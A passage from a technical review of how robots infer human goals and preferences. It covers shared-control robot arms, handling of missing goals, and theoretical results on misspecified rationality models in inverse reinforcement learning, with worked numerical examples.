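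However, the forecast starts to widen before the belief reaches 90 percent, so the robot may begin to move aside earlier. Slow detection in a corner is also less dangerous while the person's movements remain ambiguous, because the person is still moving roughly as the model predicts. The risk comes when the person reaches open space and turns away from the door.

### People who stay ambiguous

The same computation can produce the movements that hide a goal for longest. In a simulated living room with two possible goals, Bajcsy and colleagues found that the most deceptive walker zigzags. Zigzagging hid one goal for about 5 seconds, whereas walking directly to it would have revealed it in about 1 second.

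Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, tested a robot car against an opponent trained to cause accidents. The car uses a safety filter, software that overrides planned actions that would lead to danger, and the filter accounts for what the car will learn later. The opponent learned to keep the car's belief split almost evenly between a pedestrian and a Segway rider, so the car couldn't tell in time which it faced. The car still stayed safe in 94.3 percent of 1,000 trials, compared with 77.7 percent when it used a filter that ignored the belief.

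In 475 of a further 20,000 simulated trials, the opponent did something that the car's inference had ruled out. Of those 475 trials, 338 (71 percent) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5 percent of the others. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would hold, so that the car could hand over control or use a more cautious filter when it probably wouldn't. Among 20,000 trials that passed this check, 107 ended unsafely, down from 438 without it. The resulting guarantee applies only to encounters with this opponent, so both the inference and the classifier could still fail when faced with an unfamiliar kind of behaviour.

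### Robots that make people reveal their goals

A robot can also shorten the delay by acting so that the person's next move is informative. In the earlier road-crossing simulations by Hu and colleagues, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to hide their type. The car swerved left, and the person responded by moving in a direction only a pedestrian could take. Because pedestrians come back more slowly than Segway riders, the car could then turn right and pass safely in front.

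Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, plan for such moments deliberately. Their robot looks for critical decision points, states in which people with different goals would act differently. It scores each state by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

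π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next action if they have goal i, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The robot plans several moves ahead and weighs this score against progress on the task.

In the cooking test, a robot and a person take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Salad and stew share many ingredients, so the robot fetches the shared ones and leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan, which shows which of the two they are making. In simulation, the pair averaged 0.70 steps more than the 18.7 a meal requires. The average was 7.02 extra steps with a robot that only sought the most information, and 11.0 with one that updated its belief without trying to draw out the goal.

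Ghose and colleagues also tested hide-and-seek, in which the robot shows itself to drive the hider towards a decision point, then moves out of view to see which way they go. In the laboratory it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer and chasing the hider 24 steps longer.

A researcher played the human in all the real-robot trials, and the simulated cooks followed recipes on the robot's list. The method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal. A cook who drops the kale into the wrong container by mistake therefore misleads the robot just when it treats the cook's action as most informative. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) relaxes the assumption of a fixed goal with a robot that prompts people who change goals midway to act in ways that reveal their goals.

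Neither robot looks for a goal that is missing from its list, and decision points are poor places to find one. At a fork between two listed doors, almost any way forward fits one of them, so a person heading somewhere else will look like someone who has chosen a door. A corridor that leads to both doors is a better place to look. Anyone with a listed goal would keep walking there, so a person who turns back gives strong evidence of an unmodelled goal, provided the robot can compare its list with another hypothesis, such as random movement. But the listed goals all predict the same movement in the corridor, so M is close to zero there and gives the planner little reason to choose it.

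## Robot arms and shared control when the person's goal is not on the list

The robots discussed so far only had to keep out of people's way, but a robot arm often works for someone. The person steers it with a joystick or pushes it by hand, and the robot adds its own movements towards the goal it infers. If it infers the wrong goal, it directly interferes with the person's control by pushing the arm in a direction they don't want.

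In shared control (also called shared autonomy), the arm follows a weighted mix of two commands:

u = s · u_robot + (1 − s) · u_user

The robot's share of control, s, usually rises as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to steer an arm to an object behind two others. The robot's list of possible goals contained only the two in front, and the robot's share could rise to 80 percent. At that share, the arm moves 76 degrees away from the user's chosen direction if the user's and the robot's commands are equally strong and at right angles.

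Participants rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7 with this kind of help and 1.61 when they steered without help. As the arm swung between the two listed objects, one participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Nobody preferred this kind of help to the alternatives. Belsare and colleagues designed the task to be easy for people to do without help and hard for a robot with an incomplete list, so the ratings show how frustrating a missing goal can be, but not how often one occurs.

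### Learning less from a push that no objective explains

The list can also be incomplete when the robot knows where to go. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider an arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table and learns how its user wants this done. The robot scores each path x by a weighted sum of features:

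C_θ(x) = θ₁ · Φ₁(x) + θ₂ · Φ₂(x) + θ₃ · Φ₃(x)

The three features measure how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table and how close it comes to a laptop. The weights θ describe how much the user cares about each. A user who wants the cup kept away from their body has an unmodelled goal, because no setting of the weights represents that preference.

The robot infers the weights together with β, much as a robot can for walkers. It uses the same Boltzmann model, with −C_θ(x) as the value of a whole path and 1,500 sample paths as the alternatives. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence, meaning how well the objectives the robot can represent explain what the person did. They considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Each weight vector has length one, because otherwise doubling every weight would have the same effect as doubling β.

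When β is zero, every set of weights predicts the same behaviour, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's belief about the weights. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, the robot can treat the input as unexplained and either ask for clarification or ignore it.

To test this, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm by hand from the shelf to the table in four scenarios.

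| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | Inference from one demonstration | Inference from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high confidence for 10 of the 12 | Correct weights, with β near 1 (100 for the best single demonstration) |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Lower confidence still |
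| The same, from another starting position | No | For some paths, high confidence that the laptop mattered | Low confidence, slightly favouring the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Correct weights and fairly high confidence |

In the third scenario, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong objective. The robot made the opposite mistake in the fourth scenario, where its model explained people's movements poorly even though it included their objective. Under the robot's formula, the best path lowers the cup almost to the table at once and then moves it along just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually.

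A correction is harder to interpret than a demonstration, because the robot sees only a brief push and must respond while it is still moving. For this case, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, expressed as torques on the joints, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of joints, and λ sets how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. If the push was an efficient way to change a known feature, the difference is small and β̂ is high.

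If only the downward part of a push changes the listed features, a push 10 degrees off vertical wastes 3 percent of its squared force, and one 80 degrees off wastes 97 percent. For equally strong pushes, β̂ is about 32 times lower at 80 degrees. Doubling the force at the same angle also cuts β̂ to a quarter, so under this formula a forceful user's pushes seem harder to explain than a gentle user's, even when both want the same thing.

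The robot then adjusts its weights in proportion to the probability p that something on its list explains the push:

θ′ = θ − η · p · (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

η is the learning rate. A push that brings the cup closer to the table raises the weight on staying close to it. The standard method sets p to 1 and learns fully from every push, whereas at p = 0.1 the robot learns a tenth as much.

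To relate β̂ to p, Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ with different features on the robot's list, so the same push could be explained under one list and unexplained under another. β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from all of them would have learned preferences nobody had.

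Another 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's list included the relevant feature in one task of each pair but not in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β̂ ended up closer to the desired behaviour than the standard one (p = 0.001), and its weights fluctuated less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was on the list, the two robots did not differ significantly on either measure.

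Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046) but rated the two methods about equally on whether the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted. This fits how the method works, since it doesn't teach a robot with no feature for the cup's angle to hold the cup upright, but it does stop the robot from changing its height in response.

### Handing back control and learning the new task

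Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the same idea to shared control. Each intent on the robot's list has a cost function, which can describe a place to reach or a skill such as pouring. While the person steers, the robot estimates its confidence in each intent:

β̂ = t · k / (2 · (λ + C(path so far) + C(best way to finish) − C(best path from the start)))

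Here t is the number of steps so far, k is the number of dimensions of the action and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite for a perfect user. Together, the three costs give how much the person has wasted if this intent is correct. Dividing by t matters because even a good user wastes a little at every step.

The robot selects the most likely intent and gives the user a share of control equal to 1/β̂, capped at 1. With three dimensions and a negligible λ, an average waste of 0.3 per step gives β̂ = 5, so the user has 20 percent of the control. At an average waste of 1.5 per step, β̂ falls to 1 and the user has full control.

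Zurek and colleagues first tested the new method with an expert steering a simulated arm. When the expert steered straight to an unlisted goal, the probability the robot assigned to one of the listed goals soon rose to nearly 1, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. A robot that set its share of control by this probability would have taken all the control. The confidence in each listed goal stayed low, so the new method left all control to the user. A third method, which takes over as the arm nears a listed goal, pulled the arm off course because the path passed close to one.

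When the robot's confidence in every intent is below a threshold, it asks the person to demonstrate the task. It fits a neural network that gives the demonstrated paths a low cost, and adds this cost function to its list as a new intent. In the expert tests, the robot's confidence in the new intent rose as the user steered, and the robot began to help.

Eleven people tried the system with a keyboard and a simulated arm because the pandemic ruled out a laboratory study. They worked without help, with distance-based help and with confidence-based help. When the goal was on the list, confidence-based help reduced the number of key presses (p < 0.0001) and the deviation from a reference path (p = 0.0013) compared with no help. It was no worse than distance-based help, within a margin of 0.065 for relative effort.

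The other two tasks were reaching an unlisted goal and pouring from a cup, a skill the robot lacked. Before any learning, confidence-based help required less effort than distance-based help (p = 0.0005) and led to less error (p = 0.005), but it was almost indistinguishable from no help. Distance-based help produced smoother movements in the pouring task, apparently because it carried the arm firmly to the wrong place and prevented people from pouring, so smoothness alone would be a poor measure of assistance.

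Each participant then gave five demonstrations of each new task. After learning, the robot reduced the effort of reaching the new goal but not the error. It helped more with pouring, where it also made the movements more efficient. Participants rated every method poorly on the unlisted tasks until the robot had learned them, even the method that gave them control so that they didn't have to fight the robot.

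The formula averages over the whole task, so the robot responds slowly when someone changes their mind. Suppose a user with three dimensions of control takes 20 steps towards a listed goal, wasting 0.1 per step, then turns towards an unlisted one and wastes 3 per step. A new user wasting half as much per step would have full control, but for this user β̂ takes 19 steps after the turn to fall to 1. It may take longer still, because the robot has 93 percent of the control when the user turns, so it mostly determines the arm's path.

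### A clumsy user or an unknown goal

A low β̂ shows that the person's movements were inefficient for every objective on the list. A skilled user heading for an unlisted goal produces a low β̂, and so does someone with a tremor heading for a listed one. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy user may appear to be attempting something new. Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act.

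Suppose a listed goal is ten steps away. A clumsy user aims for it, but their steps alternate between 60 degrees to the left and 60 degrees to the right. A skilled user moves steadily 60 degrees to the left, towards something else. Measured by path length to the listed goal, the clumsy user has wasted 1.00 step after two steps and the skilled user 1.17, which is almost no difference. After ten steps, they have wasted 5 and 10 steps respectively.

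Watching for longer therefore helps, because the clumsy user's waste per step stays the same while the skilled user's keeps growing. Neither method uses this trend, and a clumsier user would have the same total waste as the skilled one.

The two methods reduce the ambiguity in different ways. Pooling demonstrations worked for the cup and the table because the 12 people's deviations partly cancelled out, leaving their shared objective. For corrections, the labelled pushes were used to estimate how inefficient ordinary people are when they correct something the robot's model includes. That estimate could be wrong for anyone much less steady than those 12 participants. Zurek's method tolerates moderate waste and gives the user control when there is more.

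If a robot mistakes a clumsy user for one with an unknown goal, it withdraws its help from the person who needs it most. It may also ask the user to demonstrate a task it already knows. The demonstrations would probably be as unsteady as the user's steering, and the robot would add a worse version of an intent already on its list. When a robot that learns from corrections makes this mistake, the user has to repeat the correction by pushing the robot again.

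If the robot mistakes an unknown goal for clumsiness, it resists the user's input, as in the trial with the hidden object. The harm lasts longer when the robot learns from corrections, because it keeps the wrong weights after the person lets go.

The ratings collected by Belsare and colleagues suggest that giving wrong help is a worse mistake than withholding good help. Wrong help raised frustration from 1.61 to 5.28. In a second task, people stocked a shelf with drinks, and the fixed list was mostly useful. Help made them significantly faster but barely changed their frustration, which was 2.50 without it and 2.56 with it. Since going without good help meant only some extra time and joystick effort, a robot in doubt should have left these users alone. Three of the 18 preferred no help in every task.

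But the participants came from a university campus, had an average age of 25 and could do the tasks by hand. Assistive arms are meant for people with disabilities, some of whom might be unable to finish a task without help. For them, a threshold that makes the robot hand back control too readily could be the more serious error, and it is also the error their movements are most likely to trigger.

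### Replacing the fixed list

A robot whose list is missing fewer goals has fewer chances to mistake one kind of user for the other. Belsare and colleagues put a camera on the arm's wrist and treated every object it detected as a possible goal, updating the list as objects came and went. With the hidden object, people were faster and used the joystick less than with the fixed list (p < 0.001 for both), and their frustration fell to 2.11. In a simple task for which the fixed list was complete, completion time with the camera was within 10.5 percent of that with the fixed list.

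The robot still needed a list of places to put things down, and every other goal had to be a visible object. A system that finds goals with a camera can also miss some. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) finds places to grasp in a depth image and works out which one the operator is approaching. Across 20 recorded steps by one operator, it always placed the operator's intent among the correct grasp candidates, and it took 3.7 seconds to reach a confident prediction. To avoid false detections, it ignores everything within a set distance of the table's surface, between 1 and 3 centimetres, so a bank card lying flat would never become a candidate. The robot gave no help during these tests, so they don't show what effect a missing candidate would have.

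Goals such as cleaning a plate or pouring coffee involve more than choosing an object. *CASPER* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to infer such goals from short stretches of steering. In the paper's own evaluation, the system improved performance and reduced users' mental effort compared with unassisted steering.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests goals repeatedly during the task. The robot collects suggestions until no more than 5 percent of them have come up only once, then discards those and weighs the remaining goals against the user's steering. The share of single suggestions measures how completely the robot has collected the goals the language model tends to suggest. If the user's goal is unusual, it may be among the discarded suggestions.

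The robot has two protections for when the user's goal is missing from its list. It gives no help if the user's input points more than 90 degrees away from the action for every suggested goal, and when it does help, its share of control is only 10 percent. The first protection would still let the robot push toward a suggested goal 60 degrees to one side of the user's real one. But with a 10 percent share, a robot pushing at right angles to the user's input turns the arm by only 6 degrees, compared with 76 degrees at 80 percent.

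In a study with 12 people, Fu and colleagues included a scene for which the robot had no stored skills. On the first attempt the users did all the work, and the robot used their movements to write its own skills. By the third attempt the users succeeded every time, compared with about 67 percent of the time with a rival system that was told the goal aloud. Success rates and completion times were similar to those for unassisted steering, but people spent less time using the joystick.

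Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this system. Participants complained that *CASPER* kept interrupting them with wrong guesses, which lengthened the tasks. Fu and colleagues ran both systems with the same language model, so the comparison is mainly about how each system acts on a guess. *CASPER* takes over a whole skill once the user confirms it, so a wrong guess disrupts the user more than a 10 percent nudge does.

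### Asking, and noticing a change of mind

A robot can also ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine a person's actions with vague requests such as "something healthy". A language model proposes meals that fit both, and the robot chooses actions that suit the likely ones. It asks a question when

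H > c · log n

H is the entropy of the robot's belief, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over n possible meals. Its maximum is log n, so c is the fraction of that maximum at which a question becomes worthwhile. c is high just after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking the cook too often. The rule responds only to doubt between the proposed meals, so it gives a robot that is confident in the wrong meal no reason to ask.

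In each of 967 simulated trials, the cook was making one of 30 recipes, but the robot did not know the options were limited to those 30. When the robot asked no questions, its top guess was right 57.5 percent of the time, barely more often than the 56.7 percent of a system that used only dialogue. But the robot took 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal, while the dialogue-only system took 13.4. This was partly because fetching an ingredient that several likely meals share is useful even if the top guess is wrong. When the robot asked roughly two questions per meal and used a larger language model, its accuracy rose to 78.9 percent and its unnecessary steps fell to 3.1.

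A version that had the full list of recipes, had stored ways of preparing each one and could ask questions reached 95 percent and wasted no steps. That gap is a fair estimate of how much worse the robot does without a complete list. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds, so the trials don't show whether the robot can tell a slip from a new goal by asking questions. In three trials with real people, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute at each step.

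*I've Changed My Mind* keeps the fixed list of 30 recipes but allows the cook to switch between them. The robot tracks several subsets of the cook's past actions and checks each against stored ways of making the recipes. If no subset fits any recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed and looks for a recipe that fits the newest action and as many of the earlier ones as possible, first dropping the actions that belong to the fewest recipes. In a trial with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a smoothie to a parfait, and the robot detected the change when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender.

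A mistake looks much like a change of goal here, because the robot has to find a recipe that includes the mistaken action. In one set of simulations, cooks had a 10 percent chance of making a mistake at each step. With about 14 actions per cook, roughly three quarters of the trials would contain at least one mistake. The method still identified the new goal sooner than a Bayesian filter that allows for changing goals. But a cook who invents a new dish will always appear to have switched to a listed one or made a mistake.

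Fu and colleagues address both problems by regenerating the list of goals during the task, which lets the robot follow a user from one goal to the next. They did not measure how quickly the robot responds when someone abandons a goal halfway through.

### When people step in

When someone corrects a robot, the timing of the correction is also evidence about their goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched an arm put blocks into holes. They trained a neural network on seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal, to predict when people would intervene. This network predicted interventions better than one that used only the Boltzmann measure of the motion's efficiency, which suggests that people react to more than inefficiency.

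Wang and colleagues then combined this timing model with the place where the person gripped the arm and the direction of their first movement:

P(g | correction) ∝ P(time | g)^0.8 · P(place and direction | g)^0.2

The goal g can be any point on a grid, rather than one of a short list. The points are 1 centimetre apart and cover 40 by 60 centimetres around the board. The grid includes every hole in that area, but a person's goal can still lie outside the grid or involve something other than a position.

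The combination located the goal more accurately than either kind of evidence alone when people made their corrections before the last tenth of the arm's path. A robot could therefore start helping before the person has finished the correction. But many participants waited until the arm had almost arrived, and with those late corrections included, the combination did worse than place and direction alone. By then people were often gripping the arm close to the right hole, so the position of their hand already revealed the goal.

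## Inferring goals and preferences with the wrong level of rationality

A robot arm infers a preference from an action when it learns from a push that its user wants the cup nearer the table. Researchers call this reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence is a series of actions. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a person might take to represent what they like and how much. A predictor's list of goals is a short list of reward functions, each of which rewards reaching one place.

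In reward inference, a robot looks for a reward function under which its intent model would predict the behaviour it has seen. If the model is wrong about how people choose, the robot can find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly but misdescribes what the person wants.

A wrong model of a person's rationality may not make the robot's predictions wrong at first. If the robot uses the same model to infer the person's goals and then to predict what they will do in the same room, the errors in the two steps cancel and it predicts the behaviour it observed. The errors stop cancelling when somebody locks a door or moves the furniture, or when the robot has to act on the person's behalf.

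### A wrong β in a choice between two drinks

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value:

ln(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = β · (Q(tea) − Q(coffee))

The left side is 1, so if β is 1, tea is worth one unit more than coffee to this person. An observer who assumes β = 10 infers a difference of 0.1, and one who assumes β = 0.1 infers a difference of 10. All three values of β imply that the person prefers tea, because a positive β can't change the sign of the difference.

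With more options, a wrong β multiplies every inferred difference in value by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The error matters when the robot weighs the preference against something on a different scale. If fetching the tea takes 0.5 units of effort, a robot that assumes β = 10 won't fetch it, although the person values it at 1.

This reasoning assumes that β is the same for all the person's choices. Suppose the person is alert in the morning (β = 2), when they value tea 1 unit more than coffee, and tired in the evening (β = 0.5), when they value soup 2 units more than salad. They choose tea 88 percent of the time and soup 73 percent. An observer who assumes β = 1 all day infers a difference of 2 between tea and coffee and 1 between soup and salad. The observer identifies both favourites correctly, but if the person can have only one of them, the observer gives up the soup,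 even though the person's preference for it is twice as strong.

### What each intent model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors of this kind each standard intent model can absorb. Let R\* be the person's true reward function and g the way this person really turns preferences into actions. The observer assumes a different rule, f, and with unlimited data finds a reward function R_h that satisfies

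f(R_h) = g(R\*)

The model f is robust to g if R_h is equivalent to R\* whatever the person wants. The definition also requires that f gives equivalent answers when it is correct, that f and g differ, and that the person never behaves in a way that f rules out.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the same behaviour to be best under both R_h and R\*. The stronger one also requires every possible policy, or way of behaving, to rank in the same order under both. The observer who assumed β = 1 all day meets only the weaker standard.

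| Intent model | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person also values varied behaviour) | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

An observer who assumes exact optimality must treat every action a person takes as one of the best available, which makes the inference fragile. If someone who usually orders tea orders coffee once by mistake, the observer must conclude that they like the two equally. If the person's actions differ anywhere from the truly best ones, the inferred reward function has the wrong best actions too. Even when the person makes no mistakes, the observer can learn only which actions are best, not how the others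 rank. Someone who always orders tea gives no sign of whether they prefer coffee to water.

The Boltzmann model treats a person's occasional choice of coffee as evidence that coffee is worth less. An observer can identify the best behaviour as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other. This condition is met even if the person picks tea, the best option, 34 percent of the time and coffee and water 33 percent each. The noisy walkers in the simulations with five levels of scatter also meet it, because their most likely heading was always the direct one.

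A consistent bias, however, misleads the Boltzmann observer, and more data doesn't correct the error. If someone wants to eat less but usually buys chocolate at the till, the observer infers that they want the chocolate, because it assumes that people choose better actions more often.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

An intent model also needs a discount factor, which sets how much a reward shrinks for each step the person has to wait, and the dynamics, which describe what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to an error in either, however small.

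A numerical version of their example shows why. Ann and Ben can each walk straight to work or stop at the gym on the way, and both discount future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. For Ann, the gym route is worth 1 more than the direct one. Ben's reward function is the same, except that he also loses 95 on entering the gym and gains 100 one step later. Discounted by one step, the gain is worth 95, so the two amounts cancel and Ben behaves exactly like Ann.

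An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 sees identical behaviour and infers the same reward function for both. But at 0.90 the gain of 100 is worth 90, so the gym route is worth 4 less than the direct one under Ben's true reward function and 1 more under Ann's. One inferred function can't match both people. The problem remains if the two discount factors are closer together, because larger amounts can always make up for a smaller gap.

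Wrong assumptions about the environment's dynamics cause the same problem. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples (with one number changed so that the averages match), a person who tries to step right on a slippery floor is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each movement. Another gives −1 for moving straight right or down and right, and 5 for moving up and right. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, a step right always goes straight right, which the first function values at 1 and the second at −1.

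Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether a slight error in an observer's assumptions leads to only a slight error in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). To calculate it, they remove the parts of each function that can't affect the ranking, scale both to the same length and halve the distance between them. With any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, an observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. Nearly all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so this is no better than picking one at random.

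These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Ben is an unusual person. If his loss and gain were 9.5 and 10, the observer's discount factor would shift the value of the gym route by only 0.5, too little to reverse it. Skalse and Abate point out that the result for the discount factor can fail when the reward functions are restricted, for instance to those that reward a single transition. Someone who wants only to reach one door takes the quickest route at any discount factor, if their steps are reliable. The walking predictors' short goal lists therefore protect them from this error, but the lists also leave goals out.

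### Tiny biases and large mistakes

Skalse and Abate (2024) also prove that for any continuous intent model, including Boltzmann, two people can behave almost identically and have opposite preferences. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values tea over coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25 percent of the time, while someone who values coffee over tea by the same amount chooses tea 49.75 percent of the time. A bias of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference, and it would take about 150,000 observed choices to tell either person from someone with no preference.

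The Boltzmann model's tolerance for error therefore depends on how clear the person's favourite option is. Excluding small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can be large and still consist mostly of amounts that cancel, like Ben's at the gym. But the proof uses only people who are nearly indifferent between all their options, and when β is known, getting such a preference backwards does them very little harm. The mistake is more serious when β is unknown, because a nearly even split of choices may also come from someone with strong preferences who chooses very erratically.

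Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. They describe preferences by a set of parameters θ. They measure the observer's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the intent model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's and the model's action probabilities.

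They prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence between the model and the person's actual behaviour can produce a squared error in the inferred θ of more than half the largest possible. Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ is near 0 if they like low settings and near 1 if they like high ones. This person likes low settings but is also drawn to an extremely narrow band at the top. They hardly ever land in the band, so a model that omits this quirk describes them almost perfectly. But if the robot's only observation falls in the band, it infers that they like high settings.

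The proof places such a band around every action in the data. Each observed action is then the person's most likely one only in the sense that it has the highest probability density. If the bands together hold 1 percent of the probability, five independent observations would all fall inside them about once in ten billion attempts. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to arise in practice.

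The optimistic result is a bound on the average mistake:

E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

D is the divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a preference parameter increases, the probability of any given action can rise and then fall, but cannot fall and then rise. The constant measures how sharply the logarithm of that probability curves. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of parameters fits the behaviour best.

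With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true parameters fits the person's actions worse than a perfect model would, by exactly D. The inferred parameters can't fit better than a perfect model, so they fit better than the true parameters by at most D. Under strong log-concavity, if the true parameters are a distance d from the inferred ones, they fit worse by at least c·d²/2. So c·d²/2 can't exceed D, which gives the bound. Because the bound is on the squared distance, D has to fall a hundredfold to guarantee a mistake ten times smaller.

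### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the error is measured. If the true preference for tea is 0.01 and the observer infers −0.01, Hong and colleagues' measure gives a squared error of only 0.0004, while Skalse and Abate's gives the maximum distance of 1. If the true preference is 1 and a wrong β leads the observer to infer 10, the squared error is 81 and Skalse and Abate's distance is zero. A robot needs the sign of the preference to choose between tea and coffee, and its size to decide how much effort the tea is worth.

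Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about which reward functions are possible. Hong and colleagues assume a unique best fit, which excludes pairs like Ann and Ben, whose behaviour is identical. Skalse and Abate object that real problems usually violate this assumption, and that it is unclear how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They warn that relying on the bound when its assumptions fail could lead to catastrophic inferences that nobody notices.

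Hong and colleagues show that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor grows at most in proportion to the error in that factor, but this bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, their formula allows a divergence of 500. A model in which the person picks among the five actions at random would never have a divergence above 1.6. The formula shows that the divergence shrinks as the assumed factor gets closer to the true one, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the divergence here.

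Their experiments are more informative about the size of the errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a nearer, smaller reward, and 30 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed they had neither bias and inferred how much the distant goal was worth to them. In all three worlds, small divergences between the observer's model and the person's behaviour led to small mistakes in the inferred value. The same was true when the observer inferred the location of the landing pad in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft.

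Ten people then played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human. They made the observer's model by mixing this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. The more of the human policy the model contained, the smaller the observer's error about the pad's location. But the observer had to infer only one number, and adding more of the human policy moved the model straight towards the correct one. A real designer who fixes one bias at a time might not approach the correct model so directly.

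### The wrong type of irrationality

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared larger errors, in which the observer mistakes one kind of irrationality for another. They started from the standard equation for planning, in which the value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. They changed one part of the equation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational planner, including ones who choose noisily, overestimate their control over events, expect good luck or look only a few steps ahead.

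One of their examples is a short-sighted walker on an icy grid with holes and two rewards, one near the bottom and one further off at the top. The walker plans at most four steps ahead, so they consider only the bottom reward and walk to it. An observer with the Boltzmann model assumes that the walker considered both and concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much to them as the top one, or more. But the top reward may be worth far more to them. If so, a walker who started within four steps of both would go to the top, and the observer's forecast would be wrong.

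In 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions, treating every irrational person as a Boltzmann chooser impaired reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour, because a wrong model can push the probability of the true reward function below its initial 1 in 64 while making the observer more confident in another reward function.

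In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its degree made much better inferences than one who used the Boltzmann model. An observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than the Boltzmann model. These results are compatible with the theorem that no error in the discount factor is tolerable, because each reward function in these environments had only three unknowns, which leaves much less room for large amounts that cancel out.

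Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one if the observer has the right model. They simulated drivers with four possible reward functions, each placing a different weight on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer gained 0.70 units.

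In the random environments, every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that was more informative than perfect planning. The people were all simulated, each with a single known bias. A real person has several biases at once, and an observer doesn't know in advance which ones.

### Options the person never had

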